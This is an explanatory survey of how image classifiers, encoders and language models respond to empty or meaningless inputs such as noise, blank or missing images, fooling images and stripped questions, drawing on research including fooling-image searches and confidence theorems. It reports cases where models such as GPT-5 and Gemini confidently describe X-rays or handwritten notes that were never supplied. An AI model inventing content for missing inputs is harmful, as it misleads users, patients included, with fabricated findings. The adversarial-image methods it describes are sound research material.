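# What AI models say about inputs that contain no content

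## What counts as an input without content

Image classifiers, speech recognisers and language models return an output for any input, even one that contains nothing relevant to the task, such as random noise, a black picture, a silent recording, a row of slashes or a message whose attachment failed to upload. Such inputs occur by accident in ordinary use. Researchers also use them deliberately, because the answer must then come from something other than the input, such as the training data or the wording of the question.

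In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to interpret a chest X-ray and point out anything abnormal, but attached no X-ray. GPT-5 returned a report in the two parts that radiologists use. Under "findings" it listed a heart of normal size, clear lungs, no fluid around them and no sign of a collapsed lung. Under "impression" it concluded that the X-ray showed no acute abnormality. It gave no hint that the X-ray was missing. The report might have been true of some patient, since many chests are normal, but GPT-5 had no image to base it on.

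### Emptiness depends on the question

Empty inputs can't be defined by how little information they contain, because white noise is empty but contains a lot of information by the standard measure. That measure, Shannon information, is the number of bits it takes to record a message, and unpredictable messages take the most. For example, a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, each with 256 possible levels. If a computer picks all 3,072 values at random, the picture takes 24,576 bits, and no compression method can do better on average. A picture in a single random colour takes 24 bits, and one that everyone already knows to be black takes none.

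In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured how many bits PixelCNN++, a network that predicts pictures pixel by pixel, needs to encode different kinds of picture. After training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the network needed 8.22 bits per colour value for noise, 2.21 for ordinary photographs and 0.25 for single-colour pictures. Noise takes more than 8 bits because the network assigns higher probability to patterns that photographs have and noise lacks. By this measure, a photograph of a frog falls between static and a plain square. But the photograph is enough to tell which animal is shown, while the static and the square are equally useless for that.

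An input is therefore empty relative to a question: it carries no information bearing on what someone asked. For images, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, write the relevant quantity as

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where Q is the question, V the image, A the answer and H the entropy, meaning the average uncertainty that remains. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer for someone who has only the question, and the second is the uncertainty for someone who has the image too. The difference is what the image adds. This is an average over a whole collection of questions and images. For a single image v and question q the matching condition is p(a | q, v) = p(a | q) for every answer a: the image leaves the odds of each answer exactly where the question had put them. Those odds need not be even. A question about which fracture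 an X-ray shows already makes "no fracture" unlikely.

Whether an input is empty can also depend on who reads it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in cipher. By Shannon's measure, these hold a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computing power would decrypt them, but a reader who cannot decrypt them learns almost nothing. The paper therefore defines information for a particular class of predictors, as the drop in their prediction error when they get the input instead of a "no input" symbol, ∅. If the input is statistically independent of the answer, the drop is zero for every class of predictors. Random noise meets this stricter condition for the question about the animal, but the encrypted messages do not meet it for questions about the enemy's plans.

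Fooling images are the reverse of the cipher case. People make them by searching for pictures that a classifier labels confidently although no person recognises anything in them. They are a borderline case because the search gives them features that the classifier uses, so the label does depend on the detail of the picture. But if the label names an animal, the picture carries no information about one, because no animal was photographed.

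Some inputs that seem empty contain all the evidence needed to answer certain questions. A model that is asked what a black square shows and replies "a black image" is right. If a model is asked what a candidate wrote on a blank exam page, "nothing" is as well supported as any transcription of a full page. If the scanner jammed and the page never arrived, the same answer is made up. Silence resembles the blank page. It contains no information about any words, so it counts as an empty input for a speech recogniser, but the task still has a correct answer, which is an empty transcript.

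Ahmed and colleagues accounted for this relativity in their scoring. They tested models with black pictures and with real pictures unrelated to the question, and counted a reply as sound if it flagged the problem or said what the unrelated picture actually showed. These judgments are not always easy. Two people who checked a sample of the replies by hand disagreed on 46 of 140 involving a wrong picture of the right general kind, such as another patient's scan, compared with 13 of 140 involving a black picture. An audit of 3,000 training questions also found two whose supposedly wrong picture plausibly showed what the question asked about.

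### Noise, blanks, gaps, gibberish and strangers

Studies often group different kinds of input together. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026), for instance, sorts the pictures that accompany a question into three classes: related, unrelated, and blank or noise. This is sensible for deciding whether to withhold an answer but less helpful for understanding the answer, because blank pictures and noise lie at opposite ends of Serrà and colleagues' scale, and a model may well respond to them differently.

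The difference between a blank picture and a missing one matters more than it seems to, and notation can hide it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) writes M(x, q) for a model's response to image x and question q, and M(∅, q) for its response with no image, whereas Ahmed and colleagues use ∅ for both an absent image and an all-black one. An all-black image still gives a network pixels to process. A convolutional network, long the standard design for image classifiers, slides small filters over a complete rectangle of pixels, so it cannot take a picture with a hole in it, and engineers usually paint the hole black. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in photographs. When a random half of each photograph was black, ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, tended to give the same few unrelated labels, including maze, crossword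 puzzle and carton. It was classifying the black patches that were meant to represent missing content.

Jain and colleagues then repeated the exercise with a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them as a list. They could delete patches from the list, and the model's answers stayed spread over the classes about as evenly as before. Similarly, when a chat model receives a question without its picture, its input is just shorter and contains no black square to describe.

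The obvious text input without content is the empty string, which *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) recommends for most language tasks. Others include "N/A", random words and rows of symbols. *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (2024) used GPT-4 to generate such strings, including "This is an example sentence." and "123abc". The paper scores how well each string leads into a continuation of the form "It is about …", and the scores differ widely, with 0.9996 for the example sentence and 0.0008 for a row of slashes. It also warns that a string without meaning differs from one with a neutral tone. "The film was average" is neutral but still describes the film.

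A string that has no content in one task can also have content in another. In some tasks, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question or follows from another text. An experimenter who wants a blank trial may put "N/A" in both places. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that this biases the model towards answering "yes, it follows", and suggests that this happens because the two texts match. "N/A" may not be neutral even when it appears only once. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023), correcting the language model GPT-J using its answer to "N/A" left it slightly biased towards the positive class, while correcting it using random English words did not.

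An unfamiliar input can still have content. "Out-of-distribution" describes how an input relates to the training data, while "empty" describes how it relates to a question. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates two ways in which inputs can be unfamiliar. In a covariate shift the old labels still apply, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs gets a cartoon cat. In a semantic shift they do not, as when it gets an airplane. Neither picture is empty. The cartoon contains enough to answer "cat or dog?", and in a way so does the airplane picture, although the answer is "neither", which the classifier cannot output. Conversely, a blank page may be familiar to a document reader trained on thousands of them and still reveal nothing about who left it blank.

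*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, mentions a looser definition that covers any input to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Empty inputs would fit this definition, but it doesn't separate inputs that a better classifier could label correctly, such as an airplane, from inputs that no classifier could, such as a square of static.

### Why some answer always comes out

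A classifier's last step guarantees an answer. For each class the network computes a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores z₁ to z_K into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

Every class gets a probability above zero, and the probabilities add up to one. They depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 2, 0 and 0 give the same probabilities as −98, −100 and −100. A picture that scores very low on every class can therefore still get a confident label.

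In the simplest classifier the score is linear. Bunescu (2024), in *Softmax regression*, writes it for the two-class case as z = wᵀx + b, which is the sum of each input number times its weight, plus a fixed number called the bias. With three classes, each has its own weights and bias. If the biases are 2, 0 and 0 and the input is all zeros, every product is zero and the scores equal the biases. Softmax then raises e to each score and divides by the total. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the first class gets 7.39 / 9.39, or about 79%, and the other two get just under 11% each.

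The 79% need not match anything in the world either. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* trains a separate model with every input replaced by the null symbol, and that model learns how common each label is. An ordinary classifier learns its biases and weights together from real inputs, and this training doesn't force its output for an all-zero input to match the label frequencies. Zero is also not a natural symbol for absence. Many image systems first subtract an average colour, so zeros represent a greyish picture and black becomes negative numbers.

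An engineer could add a fourth class, "nothing here". With a bias of 0, its probability on the zero input would be just under 10%, and the first class would still be the top prediction at 71%. The new label becomes useful only when the training data includes empty inputs labeled "nothing here".

Language models work under the same constraint, with a far longer list of options. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a language model as a system that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. In the book's example, the text "so long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. The system draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had about 50,000 tokens to choose from at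 each step. One token on the list marks the end of a reply, so the model stops by selecting that token.

No step in this procedure checks whether the prompt included what it refers to. A model replies "I don't see an image attached" rather than "The lungs are clear" only if training has made that reply the more likely continuation of such a prompt.

### Confidence, defaults and the range of replies

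Confidence, in the sense that applies to all these systems, is the probability a model assigns to its top answer, which was 79% in the example above. This probability cannot be determined from the tone of a reply. GPT-5's X-ray report, for example, contained no hedging, but the model may have assigned it a high or low probability.

A model is well calibrated on a set of inputs if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of the answers to which it gives about 79% confidence, about 79% are right. Good calibration on photographs doesn't guarantee good calibration on static. For some empty inputs, it hardly makes sense to measure calibration. Static doesn't show an animal, so every animal label is wrong. A missing X-ray is different because there may be a real patient whose condition the model could name correctly. A model could in principle be well calibrated on missing X-rays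 by stating how common each condition is, without seeing any image.

The default distribution is the spread of answers that a model gives when the input tells it nothing. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, measured one for GPT-3. Their prompt showed one negative and one positive film review with their labels, then offered "N/A" as the review to judge. GPT-3 put 61.8% on "Positive". Zhao and colleagues take 50% as the ideal, which is fair for a test set with equal numbers of good and bad reviews but would be wrong for a website where most reviews are kind. Other examples in the prompt, or the same ones in another order, gave other defaults, so the figure belongs to the model and prompt together. (The "calibrate" of their title means resetting the zero point, as with a kitchen scale; they note that this differs from the statistical sense.)

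Abstention means declining to answer or pointing out that the needed input is missing. False abstention is the error of declining when the input was valid and sufficient. A system that always abstained would never describe an X-ray it wasn't given, but it would be useless because it would also decline every valid input.

Models respond to empty inputs in several ways. A classifier gives a default label. A language model may do the same on a multiple-choice test, where the instructions can rule out any other response. For several benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues told models that they must select exactly one answer. When a question is open-ended, a model can invent a description. Asked to transcribe a handwritten note that nobody had sent, one of Google's Gemini models invented a reminder to check the date on the milk, and another invented an apology for not being strong enough. Asadi and colleagues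 call such a description of a non-existent picture, given without any sign of doubt, a mirage.

Degenerate text is rarer in these experiments. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting sometimes looped on questions with missing images until it hit the length limit, and Asadi and colleagues lowered the setting.

The remaining possibility is that the model acknowledges that the content is missing. Vohra, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, analysed about 11,700 replies by Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini to medical questions that came without their images. The models declined to answer in about 82% of replies because there was no image, and invented a diagnosis in the other 18%. Such counts depend on how the replies are classified. When Asadi and colleagues counted Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses from absent scans, they grouped acknowledgements, safety refusals and empty replies as "No diagnosis found",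 although only an acknowledgement tells the user that the scan is missing.

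## Confident labels for images and text that people cannot interpret

The early experiments on empty inputs used image classifiers that had no label for "nothing here". In the best known of these, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used a computer search to find pictures that a network would label with high confidence. They hoped the pictures would look like the things named, but most did not.

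### Breeding pictures for a classifier

Nguyen and colleagues used two networks, LeNet and AlexNet. LeNet was trained to recognize handwritten digits on the 60,000 training examples in MNIST, and it misclassified fewer than 1% of new digits. AlexNet was trained to recognize 1,000 classes of object on the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet, and its top label was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs.

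The search imitated evolution, without rewarding any likeness to real objects. For each class, the program kept the picture that had received the highest probability so far. At each step it picked one of these pictures at random, altered it at random and ran the result through the network. If the network gave the altered picture a higher probability for some class than it had given the picture kept for that class, the altered picture replaced it.

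The outcome depended on how the program stored a picture. In the direct encoding, every pixel had its own numbers, which started as random noise and mutated independently, so the pictures looked like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) took the coordinates of a pixel and returned its colour. Because one formula produces the whole picture and may include sine waves and bell curves, a single mutation can add stripes or mirror symmetry. CPPNs could also produce recognisable pictures, since visitors to a website called Picbreeder had already bred some by selecting the ones they liked.

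With LeNet, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, for pictures that looked nothing like digits. AlexNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, the static had a median confidence of only 21.59%, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had a picture at 99% or more. The CPPN patterns reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence was 86.7% on real photographs that it classified correctly and 60.3% on all test photographs. This comparison favors the patterns, since the program had selected only them for high confidence, but it shows that one could not distinguish a pattern from a photograph by confidence alone.

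Many of the CPPN patterns contained recognizable features of their class. The "starfish" combined orange with the blue of water, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" was a repeating grid of buttons. The search only had to produce features that distinguished a class from the other 999, not a whole object. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some copies of a repeated element, confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had raised it even where no real object has so many parts.

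They also tried gradient ascent, which calculates how to change each pixel to raise the probability of a chosen class, then makes all those changes at once. This produced mostly unrecognisable pictures that the model labelled with 99.99% confidence. When they added penalties against fine-grained detail, the pictures became easier to recognise and the confidence dropped a little. How strange a fooling image looks therefore depends partly on the search method. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) gives a later example of this dependence, obtaining pictures in a range of concepts and styles from models that had learned only to tell images apart.

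Some fooling images also worked on networks that were not used to find them. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64.4% of each other's images, far more than chance would produce with 1,000 labels, but both were at least 99% confident on only 6.1%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreed on the label for only about one image in five. When the search used the average of three networks, it still found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 classes.

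### Noise without any search

Plain noise is a clearer case of an empty input than a fooling image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used the term "rubbish class" for inputs that a person would place in none of the categories. They gave 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on MNIST. For 98.35% of the images, the network assigned more than half of its probability to a single digit, and its average confidence in those cases was 92.8%.

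Part of this might come from softmax, which makes the probabilities of the ten digits add up to 100%. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore replaced it with ten separate yes-or-no outputs, all of which could be close to zero. The network still detected a digit in 68% of the noise pictures, at an average confidence of 87.9%. A simple linear classifier was wrong on 59.8%. Only a network that responds solely to inputs close to stored examples made no mistakes.

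The false labels were very unevenly distributed. Of the noise images that the network classified as digits, it labeled 45.3% as 5 and none as 8. A network trained on CIFAR-10 labeled 49.7% of its false positives as frogs and none as airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships or trucks. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so the frequency of frogs in the training data cannot explain this result. The green-brown texture of frog images may resemble noise more than the other classes do, but the experiment did not test that.

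Goodfellow and colleagues took one gradient step from a noise image towards the class they wanted the model to report. A single attempt succeeded 75.3% of the time on average across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and 24.7% of the time for airplanes, the hardest class. They concluded that evolving images over thousands of generations was unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet.

### Adding a label for fooling images

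On MNIST, training networks to give fooling images their own label did not stop new images from fooling them. Nguyen and colleagues added 6,000 CPPN images to the training set as an eleventh class and trained a new network. They then evolved new images to fool it, added 1,000 of those to the class, and repeated the process until they had fifteen networks. Median confidence on the new fooling images fell to 72.52% for one network but was 99.15% for the last, even though fooling images made up about a quarter of its training set.

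On ImageNet the same remedy seemed to work. After Nguyen and colleagues trained the network with 9,000 fooling images in a 1,001st class, the median confidence for newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But when they gave the new network 70 Picbreeder images that people could recognise, it put 45 of them into the new class. It had learned the style of CPPN images, which is very different from that of photographs, rather than the absence of an object. This also explains why the remedy failed on MNIST, where CPPN images and real digits both have bold strokes on a plain background. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly found that training eliminated errors on noise without harming accuracy on real pictures, but noise plus one gradient step still fooled the network.

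### Nearly blank images

The effect persists in newer networks. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated both evolutionary searches. On AlexNet, median confidence was 90.81% for CPPN patterns and 25.89% for static, close to the original results. They then tested ResNet-50, a later convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer from 2020. With the original search budgets, CPPN patterns reached 51.62% on ResNet-50 and 79.48% on the transformer. Static reached 28.67% on ResNet-50 and 95.08% on the transformer, so the newest of the three designs was by far the easiest to fool with static.

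Their own method is simpler than evolution. It starts from a black picture, changes one colour value of one random pixel, and keeps the change if the probability of the chosen class rises. After 50,000 trials per class the pictures were still almost entirely black:

| Network | Median confidence | Pixels changed | Median confidence after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.85% | 2.35% | 97.24% |
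| ResNet-50 | 98.02% | 1.25% | 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.61% | 3.62% | 99.99% |

The last column needs some care because, after adding a class of fooling images, Gupta and colleagues let the search run three times as long and retrained only the final layer of each network. Nguyen and colleagues had trained a whole new AlexNet. That may be why CPPN patterns still reached 83.97% on the retrained AlexNet in *SPOOF*, compared with 11.7% in 2014.

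Current systems often use an encoder instead of a classifier. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers rather than dividing probability among labels. Software then compares that list with the list for a caption or another picture using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) applied the one-pixel search to CLIP, which matches pictures with text, and to DINOv3, which was trained on pictures alone. With CLIP, a plain white canvas had an average similarity of 0.176 to captions such as "a photo of a" followed by a class name, while real photographs of the class scored 0.267. Canvases with 0.29% of their colour values changed scored 0.331, and 94.1% of them matched their intended caption better than any of the other 999. With DINOv3, 85.8% of the canvases matched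 their target.

The same number of random changes left the match near chance, so a strong match depends on the search and not on the specks alone. The canvases transferred poorly even between two versions of CLIP, and cropping, blurring or compressing them spoiled the effect. In one medical example, an altered black canvas ranked above 500 real chest X-rays as a match for a radiology report. When the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, whether the canvas was a lung X-ray, it correctly described a black image "with no diagnostic content". The search had targeted a different network, so the example does not show whether a search against Qwen itself would succeed.

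### What people see in fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues called their images unrecognisable without testing people on them. Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran such tests in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They showed 200 participants 48 of the CPPN images, each with AlexNet's label and a label from another image, and asked which one the machine had chosen. Participants picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time. In further experiments, Zhou and Firestone used AlexNet's second choice as the alternative, offered all 48 labels at once, or just asked "What is this?". For images of static, they showed participants eight at a time and asked which one matched a label such as "robin". They mostly reported the share of participants who did better than chance, which was high throughout, and concluded that people and machines classify these images in related ways.

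Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to that measure. With 48 images and 48 labels, pure guessing gives one match on average. A participant with two matches therefore counted as agreeing with the machine, as did half of those with exactly one, and by this rule about 45% of blindfolded participants would have agreed. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average share of matching answers from the same data:

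| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Eight images of static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. People's choices carry some information about the machine's label, but someone who used them to predict it from 48 options would be wrong nine times in ten. Agreement also varied widely between images, which the average doesn't show. The image labeled "chainlink fence" does look like one, but agreement on 21 of the 48 images was at or below chance.

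Dujmović and colleagues suspected that participants were ruling out labels by colour or outline. To test this, they showed people ten images with four labels each, one of which was the network's choice. When the other three were random, 100 participants agreed with the network 49.8% of the time, where chance was 25%. Another 100 participants saw alternatives that shared a visible feature with the image. For example, the network labelled an image with a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement fell to 28.5%. The researchers had picked these alternatives by eye to be difficult, so 28.5% is not a neutral estimate of what people perceive. However, the network chose from 1,000 labels, including the difficult ones, and gave its choice over 99% confidence.

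The choice of image mattered as much as the choice of labels. Other participants picked the most and least typical of five fooling images for each class. People agreed with the network well above chance on the most typical images and below chance on the least typical, although the network was equally confident in both. Agreement was at chance for the static evolved to fool LeNet. Dujmović and colleagues also made new static with a gradient method, and agreement was no better than chance for any of those images. They then selected 20 images that nearly all of ten different networks labelled alike. Two randomly chosen networks agreed on such an image over 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternative labels were difficult.

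The term "fooling image" thus covers everything from crude but fair drawings of the named object to static in which people find nothing. None of these images shows a real starfish or volcano, but neither does a child's drawing, and labelling a child's drawing as the object it depicts wouldn't normally be considered a mistake.

### Scraps of photographs and questions

Removing most of an ordinary image can also leave an input that people cannot interpret. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, did this with CIFAR-10 photographs. They repeatedly blanked out the pixel whose removal hurt the network's confidence least, until 5% of the pixels remained. The networks classified these reduced images almost as accurately as whole photographs (94.76% against 95.17% for one network) and with slightly more confidence. Four people who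 tried the same task got 19.2% right, where guessing gives 10%. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people.

A network called Inception v3 needed, on average, 9% of the pixels in an ImageNet photograph to label it with 90% confidence. Those pixels were mostly near the edges of the image. In a photograph of a pizza, they traced the plate and the table. In one of a giant panda they included bamboo, and in one of a traffic light they showed sky.

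Unlike fooling images, these scraps come from real photographs, so they may contain real evidence about the object. Carter and colleagues tested this by training new networks only on scraps. These networks reached about 95% accuracy on scraps of unseen CIFAR-10 photographs, and the researchers concluded that the scraps hold valid statistical signals. But the first network's label had guided the choice of pixels, so the positions of the pixels alone could have revealed that label to the new networks. Choosing pixels at random avoids this problem, and networks trained on a random 5% of each photograph were still right about 50% of the time, five times the rate of guessing. A few scattered pixels therefore do carry a good deal of information about the object, though the 95% figure may overstate how much.

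Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, had earlier removed words from questions. They defined the importance of a word x_i in an input x as

g(x_i | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without x_i),

where f(y | x) is the model's confidence in its original answer y. They repeatedly deleted the least important word for as long as the answer stayed the same. One model had to answer questions from a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla. Asked what Tesla spent Astor's money on, it correctly selected "Colorado Springs experiments" with confidence 0.78. The question shrank to the single word "did", and the model gave the same answer with confidence 0.91.

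The shortened questions averaged 2.27 words across the whole test set. People scored 31.72 out of 100 on them, down from 80.58 on the full questions, and had almost no preference between them and questions cut down at random. The model's answers stayed the same because the procedure stops before an answer changes.

The paragraph remained in place throughout, so the model could still draw an answer from it, but the shortened question no longer indicated which part to use. The clearest example is a question about where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl. The paragraph gives one place for the Broncos and another for the Panthers, and "Broncos" was the first word removed from the question. The model still answered "Stanford University", which is correct for the Broncos, with about the same confidence. If it hardly used the team's name, it might well have given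 the same answer for the Panthers.

These were small models built for single tasks. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes a loosely similar experiment on large language models, which deletes characters from prompts containing worked examples for as long as the content of the output stays the same. On average, 79% and 86% of the characters could be deleted for two models with about 70 billion parameters, and 52% for one with 8 billion. This shows how redundant such prompts are, but not that a person would find the remaining text meaningless.

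### Does confidence on nonsense rule out understanding?

The inference that networks understand nothing about robins because they label static as a robin depends on three assumptions. These are that the static is unrelated to the label, that the networks are truly confident in the label, and that a system with any understanding of robins would not be confident in it.

An input may be related to its label in ways that people cannot see. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed this for text in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They searched for garbled strings, full of stray code and symbols, from which two small language models could reconstruct an ordinary passage. They then asked other models questions about the passage, which described things that do not exist, so the models could not answer from memory. GPT-4o answered 88% correctly from the garbled version and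 98% from the original. Some of this success came from spotting keywords, since GPT-4o answered 61% correctly from passages whose words were only shuffled and mixed with symbols. On arithmetic problems, where keywords help less, the figures were 53% for the garbled strings, 25% for the shuffled ones and 95% for the originals. Text that people cannot read can therefore still have content, although Goodfellow and colleagues' noise has none, because random numbers have no connection with any digit.

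Zhou and Firestone point out that a softmax applied to their participants' choices could also yield high confidence scores for fooling images. That is fair for the few images on which people agreed. For most of the 48, people's choices were widely spread, and AlexNet's label ranked ninth or tenth on average. Forced choice also does not fully explain the confidence, because the network with ten independent outputs could have rejected every digit and usually did not, and CLIP's similarity scores involve no forced choice.

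The weakest assumption is that understanding would prevent such errors. The search makes tens of thousands of attempts against a fixed network, and nobody can do that to a person. Two studies hint that people are susceptible too. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that small changes designed to mislead networks also swayed people who saw the pictures only briefly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also reports an influence on people. The effect is small, however. Dujmović and colleagues put the loss of accuracy in the 2018 study at under 10%.

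A more telling result is that researchers could easily change how models responded to nonsense without making them worse on real inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues removed the errors on plain noise with no loss of accuracy on real pictures. Feng and colleagues trained their models to be uncertain about shortened questions. The Tesla question could then be cut only to "spend Astor money on ?" rather than to "did", and accuracy on full questions rose slightly. If a network can lose its confidence in noise and still recognise digits just as well, that confidence was poor evidence about how it recognises digits.

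A common reply to the whole argument is that networks use features that are predictive but unlike the ones people use. The bamboo, the plate, and Carter and colleagues' random scraps support this reply, but the nearly blank canvases of 2026 fit it less well. A feature that predicts spaniels in photographs should be useful to any network trained on photographs, yet those canvases hardly worked on a second version of CLIP. They seem to exploit quirks of one network. The CPPN patterns of 2014 are an intermediate case, because their labels often carried over to another network of the same design but less often to one of a different design.

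## Confidence far from the training data

Random noise is unlike anything in a classifier's training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up almost any input far enough makes a common kind of classifier assign nearly 100% confidence to some class. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) finds that as inputs become more unfamiliar, a network's predictions often drift towards the same cautious answer for every input. These results are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because they concern different ways of moving away from the training data. Neither establishes how confident a classifier will be on noise of ordinary brightness.

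### Scaling an input up

The theorem covers networks built from linear steps and rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Convolutional networks fit this description, including those with the usual kinds of pooling. As long as no unit switches between its two states, the whole network amounts to a single linear formula. The switching points divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within region l the class scores are

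f(x) = Vˡx + aˡ,

where x is the input, Vˡ has one row of weights for each class and aˡ has one constant for each class.

Now multiply x by a growing number α, which for a picture means turning up the brightness without limit. The scaled inputs lie on a straight line that starts at the all-zero input. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so a line that leaves a region can't come back to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the score gap between the leading class k and any other class j is

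f_k(αx) − f_j(αx) = α(v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j),

where v_k and v_j are the rows of weights for the two classes. The constants stay fixed while the rest grows in proportion to α. Softmax depends only on the gaps, so the probability of class k tends to 1.

Suppose there are two classes and the constants are zero. A gap of 1 gives the leading class a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Multiplying the input by ten raises the gap to 10 and the probability to 99.995%. The extra confidence is unjustified because the input is brighter but has the same pattern.

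The proof requires that no two classes have identical rows of weights in any region, because the gap between their scores would stop growing. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition because they find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant. The theorem holds for "almost" every direction because in a few exact directions two classes' scores tie for the fastest growth.

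Adjusting the scores afterwards doesn't help. The usual adjustment, temperature scaling, divides all scores by a fixed number before the softmax. Dividing by two turns a gap of 10 between scores into a gap of 5, but an input twice as large brings the gap back to 10. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) reports a test on random noise multiplied by 2,000. A CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 98.7% without temperature scaling and 98.4% with it.

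Kristiadi and colleagues' remedy replaces the fixed weights of the last layer with a bell curve of plausible weights and averages the predictions. In the two-class case, this divides the gap by a measure of uncertainty that also grows with the input, so the ratio levels off. They proved that this keeps confidence under a limit below 100%. With ten classes, where they had no proof, confidence on the scaled noise fell to 17.4% for CIFAR-10 but remained at 99.9% for MNIST. The CIFAR-10 figure somewhat overstates the method's success, because they had used uniform noise to help choose the width of the bell curve.

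Some designs avoid the problem. In a radial basis function network, the scores depend on how close the input is to stored examples. Far from all of them, every score fades to zero, and each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. This explains why a network of this type was the only one that made no mistakes on noise in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments.

The theorem doesn't cover GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that many current networks use. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14 of 15 small GELU networks trained to compute x² had outputs that grew without limit in both directions, so smoothing alone doesn't prevent this growth. Transformers, however, also contain layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves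 that a single such layer keeps the average output bounded however far the input is from the training data. The proof applies to infinitely wide networks, and the average is taken over random starting weights. Bounded scores can still produce high confidence. If the gap between two scores never exceeds 10, confidence can still reach 99.995%.

### Drifting towards a constant

The constant that Kang and colleagues describe is the best single answer for a network that has to ignore its input. For a classifier trained in the usual way, this is the list of class frequencies in the training data, so if 30% of the training pictures show cats, "cat" gets 30%. For a network that predicts a number with an error bar, it is the average of the training values with a wide error bar.

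Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, including CIFAR-10, ImageNet, skin lesions, faces labelled with ages and Amazon reviews. They then tested the networks on inputs that differed from the training data, such as corrupted photographs, sketches, blurred faces, lesions of patients from other countries and reviews by other users. To measure how unfamiliar these inputs were, they trained a simple classifier to tell them from the training inputs. The more easily it did so, the closer the original networks' predictions tended to be to the constant. This held for images and text, and for three ways of training.

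They measured the distance for each prediction separately and then averaged the distances. This matters because a network that labeled some noise images cats and others ships, with high confidence each time, could still match the class frequencies on average.

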